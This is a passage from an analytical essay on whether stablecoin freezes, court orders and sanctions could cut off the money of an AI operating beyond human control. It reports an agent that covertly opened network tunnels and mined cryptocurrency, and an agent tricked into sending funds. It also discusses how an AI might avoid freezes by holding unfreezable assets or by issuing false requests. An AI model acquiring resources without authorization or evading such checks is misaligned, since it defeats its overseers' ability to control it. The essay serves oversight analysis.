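5. The AI still has much of its wealth in tokens that an issuer can freeze.
6. The AI needs that money for what it is doing.

This list is an inference from how freezes work, and nobody has tested it on an AI.

### Noticing the AI and finding its addresses

An AI that steals is the easiest kind to catch, because its victim would complain. If it took Carla's million, a detective could trace the tokens without learning that the thief was a program. Tether froze the USDT from the Binance theft two days before the FBI said who had taken it.

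Tether has a very good record of freezing addresses once an authority publishes them. Bitquery found that Tether had frozen all 180 of the Ethereum and Tron addresses on OFAC's list, though that count doesn't show how much money was left in them. No government publishes a list of the other 10,865 addresses Tether has frozen. Somebody had to find each of them, which is why Bitquery calls Tether's slowness "a detection problem".

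When an AI gets its money by earning or trading, there is no victim to report it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, warn that an AI outside human control could raise money through routine trading and look like any other trader until it was too late. Payment data support this concern, since even researchers looking for AI payments can't reliably tell them from payments made by a simple script.

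Marino and Juels also collect three incidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to send a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in ether. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels and mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt lost money, so a freeze would have had to target whoever received it. Only the Alibaba agent was trying to acquire money that its developers didn't intend it to have. The developers, who could inspect the systems it ran on, found out, but an issuer watching the blockchain would probably have noticed nothing.

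An investigator may still be able to trace the money to a person. Most of the money that reaches frozen addresses starts at a licensed exchange, according to Bitquery, and six of Binance's wallets each funded about 1,400 addresses that Tether later froze. An exchange knows who its customers are, so if Ana funded her agent from an exchange account, an investigator could find her through it. This would be harder if the AI had earned its money from other software.

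An issuer can freeze tokens without knowing who holds them, as long as it knows their address, and a theft alone often reveals the address. Bitquery's findings and Marino and Juels' argument both support the objection that a freeze works only on a holder whom somebody has already identified, but the objection is slightly overstated. It is much stronger for an AI that has done nothing to make anyone look at its address.

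### A ground for freezing when nobody knows who is behind the address

Tether's terms are broad enough that it could act against an AI on the same evidence it would use against any thief. If an AI had earned its USDC honestly, developers who were worried about it would probably have to persuade a court or a law enforcement agency before Circle acted.

A court can issue a freezing order without knowing the holder's name. In *Wilden v Person Unknown* (2026), the English High Court considered a worldwide freezing order against a caller the claimant knew only by the alias Brian Smith. The claimant, Stephen Wilden, a German company director, had lost about 32 bitcoin, worth almost €2.6 million, to the caller. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders*, reports that the court granted the order and a disclosure order against the exchange Huobi.

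Binance obtained a far larger order in Abu Dhabi on 18 November 2026, again against "persons unknown". InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026) reports that the order covers $6.5 billion and that Binance can serve it through the blockchain. The order comes with a list of 26,000 addresses, and exchanges and issuers are notified whenever the list changes. The court also made orders against named firms that had frozen some of the stolen assets, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

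Orders like those against the named firms would matter most with an AI, because a judge can't usefully threaten a program with prison but can order the company that controls the token contract to freeze the tokens. The company can comply without knowing what kind of holder it is freezing. American forfeiture cases work in a similar way, and a lawful order under the GENIUS Act has to specify the tokens or accounts but doesn't have to name the holder.

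A court could therefore probably reach an AI's stablecoins, but this is an inference. As far as anyone knows, Wilden and Binance were both pursuing human thieves, and neither court had to decide what happens if the "person unknown" is not a person. Someone also has to bring the case, as Wilden and Binance did after losing money, and nobody has an obvious claim against an AI that sold its services and kept the proceeds.

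### The Tornado Cash ruling

A sanctions listing is harder to use against an AI, because sanctions law concerns foreign countries, foreign people and their property. The closest precedent is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the sanctions against Tornado Cash, the service that pooled many users' deposits.

The main statute behind those sanctions lets the president block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Six users of Tornado Cash argued that the service was not a foreign national or person, that its programs were not property, and that it had no interest in them. The judges decided only whether the programs were property.

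The appeals judges held that property must be something a person can own, which requires at least some control over it. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed the developers' control over at least 20 of the programs. After that, nobody could change or delete those programs or keep anyone from using them. A lower court had compared the programs to a vending machine, but the appeals judges answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. They concluded that nobody could own the programs, so the Treasury couldn't block them.

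The Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash ruling doesn't protect an AI's stablecoins from being frozen. A person can own a USDT balance, and Tether can stop it from moving. The court distinguished programs that nobody controls from programs with an operator, and the token contracts of Tether and Circle both have operators. Most AI models also differ from the Tornado Cash programs because a company owns the model and can delete its own copies. The ruling would fit an AI only if the AI ran as a program that nobody could alter or switch off. Even then, Tether could freeze the USDT at that program's address.

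The judges left open the harder question of whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" under the statute, or had an "interest" in the programs. An AI is not a foreign national in any ordinary sense. If a foreign person or government ran it, OFAC could list them and add the AI's addresses to the entry. The Paypers reports that OFAC added two addresses to the entry for Iran's central bank in April 2026, the day after Tether froze them. If an American company's AI escaped the company's control, there might be no foreign interest for OFAC to block. That is a reading of the statute's words, and no court has tested it on an AI.

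The judges admitted that some "uncontrollable technology" would fall outside OFAC's authority and left it to Congress to close the gap. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) replies that the authorities can still pursue people, since "invariably, people are involved in a technology". Tornado Cash's developers, for example, faced criminal charges. Pursuing people would help less with an AI that no longer followed anyone's instructions, although somebody would still have built it and somebody would be supplying its computers.

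The ruling binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it limits only the Treasury, which lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Without a valid listing, Circle would have had no ground under its policy to block the addresses, but Tether's terms would have allowed a freeze with or without one.

### An AI with $10 million

Suppose an AI holds $10 million, partly in USDT and partly in ether, and Tether freezes its USDT. The amount caught is

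caught = S × (1 − g)

where S is the value held in USDT and g is the share of it that leaves before the freeze. The holdings in this table are invented. The values of g are Bitquery's measurements, except in the top row, which assumes that Tether acts before anything moves.

| When Tether freezes the address | g | $9m USDT, $1m ether | $6m USDT, $4m ether | $1m USDT, $9m ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
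| Before anything leaves (assumed) | 0% | $9.00m | $6.00m | $1.00m |
| Within 7 days, Ethereum | 41.0% | $5.31m | $3.54m | $0.59m |
| Within 7 days, Tron | 71.9% | $2.53m | $1.69m | $0.28m |
| After more than 180 days, Ethereum | 88.3% | $1.05m | $0.70m | $0.12m |
| After more than 180 days, Tron | 99.2% | $0.07m | $0.05m | $0.01m |

If the AI holds $6 million in USDT, a freeze within a week catches 35 percent of its wealth when the USDT is on Ethereum and 17 percent when it is on Tron. A freeze after more than six months catches 7 percent on Ethereum and 0.5 percent on Tron. The amount held in USDT matters as much as the speed of the freeze. Tether would catch more if the AI held $9 million in USDT on Ethereum and the freeze took several days than if it held $1 million and the freeze was instant.

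These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because ordinary spending and a few very large addresses inflate Bitquery's rates. For a typical address on Ethereum, the top row may be more accurate than the second. But an AI might move tokens faster than the holders in Bitquery's data, because software can act at any hour. Nobody has measured this, and there are no comparable rates for USDC.

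The table's figures also apply only if somebody finds the address. If the chance of that were one in four (another invented figure), the average amount frozen in the $3.54 million case would drop to about $0.89 million.

TRM Labs estimates that issuers froze 42 percent of the loss in the Binance theft. Tether froze nearly all of the stolen USDT, so g was probably close to zero, and the main limit was how much of the stolen funds was in other assets. An AI with $10 million in the same mix of assets would have lost about $4.2 million and kept $5.8 million.

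Later work added little to that share. Coin Insider's *$27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* gives Binance's own total for assets frozen or intercepted as about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the loss. The thieves therefore kept more than half, even though the response was extremely fast and had the support of federal investigators and the world's largest exchange.

### Would a capable AI keep its money in stablecoins?

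Marino and Juels think that an agent that learned to avoid the points where companies can intervene could move cryptocurrency "without impediment". If they are right, the AIs that people most want to stop would hold the least in stablecoins. The incidents they collect don't settle this. AIxbt held ether, but more likely because its developers gave it ether than because it chose ether to avoid freezes. There is no public example of an AI choosing what to hold with a freeze in mind.

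An AI would also have reasons to keep some stablecoins. Nearly all the money that agents spend through x402 is in USDC, and sellers who quote prices in dollars want to be paid in something that holds its dollar value. Bitcoin's price changes too much to be convenient for paying bills, and converting large sums is expensive, as the Binance thieves found on Tron.

Some assets other than stablecoins can also be frozen. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks that found 16 with active functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with fairly small changes. About four-fifths of the networks were in neither group, and bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could be asked to freeze them.

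A freeze would probably work best against an AI that held whatever its operator had given it, such as a hijacked agent, a badly configured one, or one that overspent because it misunderstood its task. These agents could do real damage, so a freeze could still be useful, but it would be a much weaker check on an AI that planned around it.

### What losing the money would change

Whether a freeze stops an AI depends on what bills the AI has to pay and what else it can pay them with, because the freeze itself doesn't switch off the computer the AI runs on.

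The same freeze could do far more harm to a large AI system than to a small one, because the large one costs more to run. In the table's case where the freeze works perfectly and catches $9 million, the AI still has $1 million in ether. If the price of ether holds, that would pay for 20 months of servers at $50,000 a month (again an invented figure), but only one month at $1 million a month.

Some agents depend directly on their balance. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on Solana that halts automatically when its wallet is empty. Its operator can stop it more directly, though, because each step needs a proof from the operator's computer and a signature from a key the operator holds.

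A freeze might not trigger such an agent's automatic halt. Frozen tokens stay at the address, so an agent that kept its funds in USDC and checked only its balance would carry on until it needed to make a payment. This is an inference from how freezes work on Solana, and the paper does not test it.

For other AIs, the money may matter very little. An AI running on its operator's own servers doesn't have to pay for hosting, and one that has already bought what it wanted loses only the money it has left. An AI that still needed the money would have a reason to get more elsewhere, perhaps by worse means than before. Marino and Juels argue that money helps with almost any goal, so an AI may seek it even when nobody asked it to.

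### Stablecoins as a way to govern an AI's money

Stablecoins could serve as a check on an AI because, unlike ether, they put a company between the AI and its money. Marino and Juels mostly argue that blockchains make agents hard to stop, but they concede that the controls in stablecoin contracts weaken this claim. They add that money launderers still like stablecoins, which they think suggests that these controls "have their limits". That is fair, though the popularity of stablecoins among launderers doesn't show what share of their money an issuer could freeze.

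One advantage of a freeze over many other safeguards is that it works the same way whether the AI is honest, confused or trying to deceive its developers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that protections inside AI models will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy, and that security has to come from the systems around them. That passage doesn't discuss freezes, but a freeze is a protection outside the model.

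An issuer also doesn't need the AI's private key to recover the money. On 1 December 2026, an administrator of USD1, World Liberty Financial's stablecoin, moved $27.82 million in frozen tokens out of an address connected with the Binance theft without the holder's involvement, Coin Insider reports. Tether and Circle can do something similar by issuing replacement tokens.

Marino and Juels go further, proposing that an issuer could ask for evidence that a human had approved a transaction that looked unusual, such as a biometric check in a phone app. The present contracts check lists of addresses and can't hold back a single suspicious payment, but an issuer could freeze the address and release it once a person came forward. This would make deliberate use of a side effect of the existing procedures for lifting a freeze, which all require a person or a company to make the claim.

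The test would be rough, because many people who hold stablecoins don't want to identify themselves and would fail it along with the AIs. An AI might also find somebody willing to approve its payments, and Marino and Juels want research into how agents could trick people into doing so. Ordinary agents that make thousands of small payments would be hard to run if a human had to approve every unusual one.

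Other researchers would rather have less human control over agents' money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants blockchains to let agents act as "economic peers to humans", with identities and reputations of their own. An agent that kept its money in USDC would fall short of that, because Circle could freeze it. Allen and colleagues see both sides. They count it as a promising feature of cryptocurrency payments that agents can avoid the human-ownership model of ordinary finance, and they also list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers. They say that research still has to establish which of the threats are realistic. (Ari Juels co-edited their survey, so it is not independent support for his paper with Marino.)

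### The people behind an AI's address

Freezing an AI's address may affect only the AI, or it may lock up a person's savings. Suppose Ana gives her agent 2,000 USDT for research, and an attacker hijacks the agent and uses it to steal USDT, which arrives at the same address. Tether can't freeze only the stolen USDT, so if it freezes the address, Ana loses the use of her own money because of a theft that neither she nor anyone she hired decided to commit.

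A person whose stablecoins were frozen could at least ask for them back. An AI with no operator couldn't, because no court treats it as a claimant and it can't sign a forfeiture claim under penalty of perjury. Xu also starts from the fact that agents lack a legal identity, and proposes giving them a blockchain identity. That kind of identity would not fix this problem, because courts want to know which person or company is making the claim.

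This is unfair to the AI only if an AI can have a claim to money, which none of these writers establishes. People who deal with the AI have a simpler complaint. If Ben does a week's work for an AI he thinks is a small company, and Tether freezes its address before he is paid, he has earned the money but has nobody to sue for it. If the AI paid him before the freeze, investigators may follow the tokens to his address. He could argue that he gave something of value in return and had no reason to be suspicious, but he would have to explain why he worked for a customer he can't identify.

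Freezes aimed at humans already catch innocent people, such as the users of the ckUSDC bridge. An AI holder makes this problem worse in one respect, because there may be no operator to come forward and show whose money is whose. These points are inferences from the existing remedies, since no reported dispute has yet involved an AI holder.

### False requests and self-interested decisions

An issuer that can freeze an AI's stablecoins can also freeze everyone else's. Elem and Talmon warn that such powers create an "additional attack/abuse surface", and that even an unused power changes how much people must trust whoever holds it. They also find that a small group of key holders can act quickly but has more discretion, while a decision by wider vote is easier to defend but may come too late. If issuers had to freeze funds before software could move them, they would be pushed toward using the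 small group.

A judge who hears only one side can be misled. Mondaq's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against Binance hot wallet* describes a plaintiff who reported a theft and traced the coins to several addresses, including a wallet that Binance used for everyday payments. The plaintiff obtained injunctions without giving Binance notice. Binance, which could afford to contest the case, objected that the plaintiff hadn't told the court everything it should have, and the court later lifted the injunction over the wallet. A company that freezes tokens at a police officer's request, without a hearing, has even less chance to learn the other side.

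Fear of AI could make false freeze requests easier. Somebody who wanted a competitor's money frozen could claim that a rogue AI controlled the address, and the competitor would have to prove that it didn't. An AI could also send a false request itself. These are possibilities rather than documented cases, but they give issuers a good reason to ask for evidence of harm, such as a theft, before acting on a claim about what the holder is.

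Tether and Circle also earn reserve income on the tokens that agents hold, which gives them a commercial reason not to treat AI control as suspicious in itself. That policy may be sensible anyway, but companies that profit from AI customers would be deciding which of them to cut off.

A freeze leaves a public record, and the issuer can reverse it. These safeguards protect holders mostly after a freeze has happened. They also depend on somebody objecting, and an AI without an operator has nobody to object for it.
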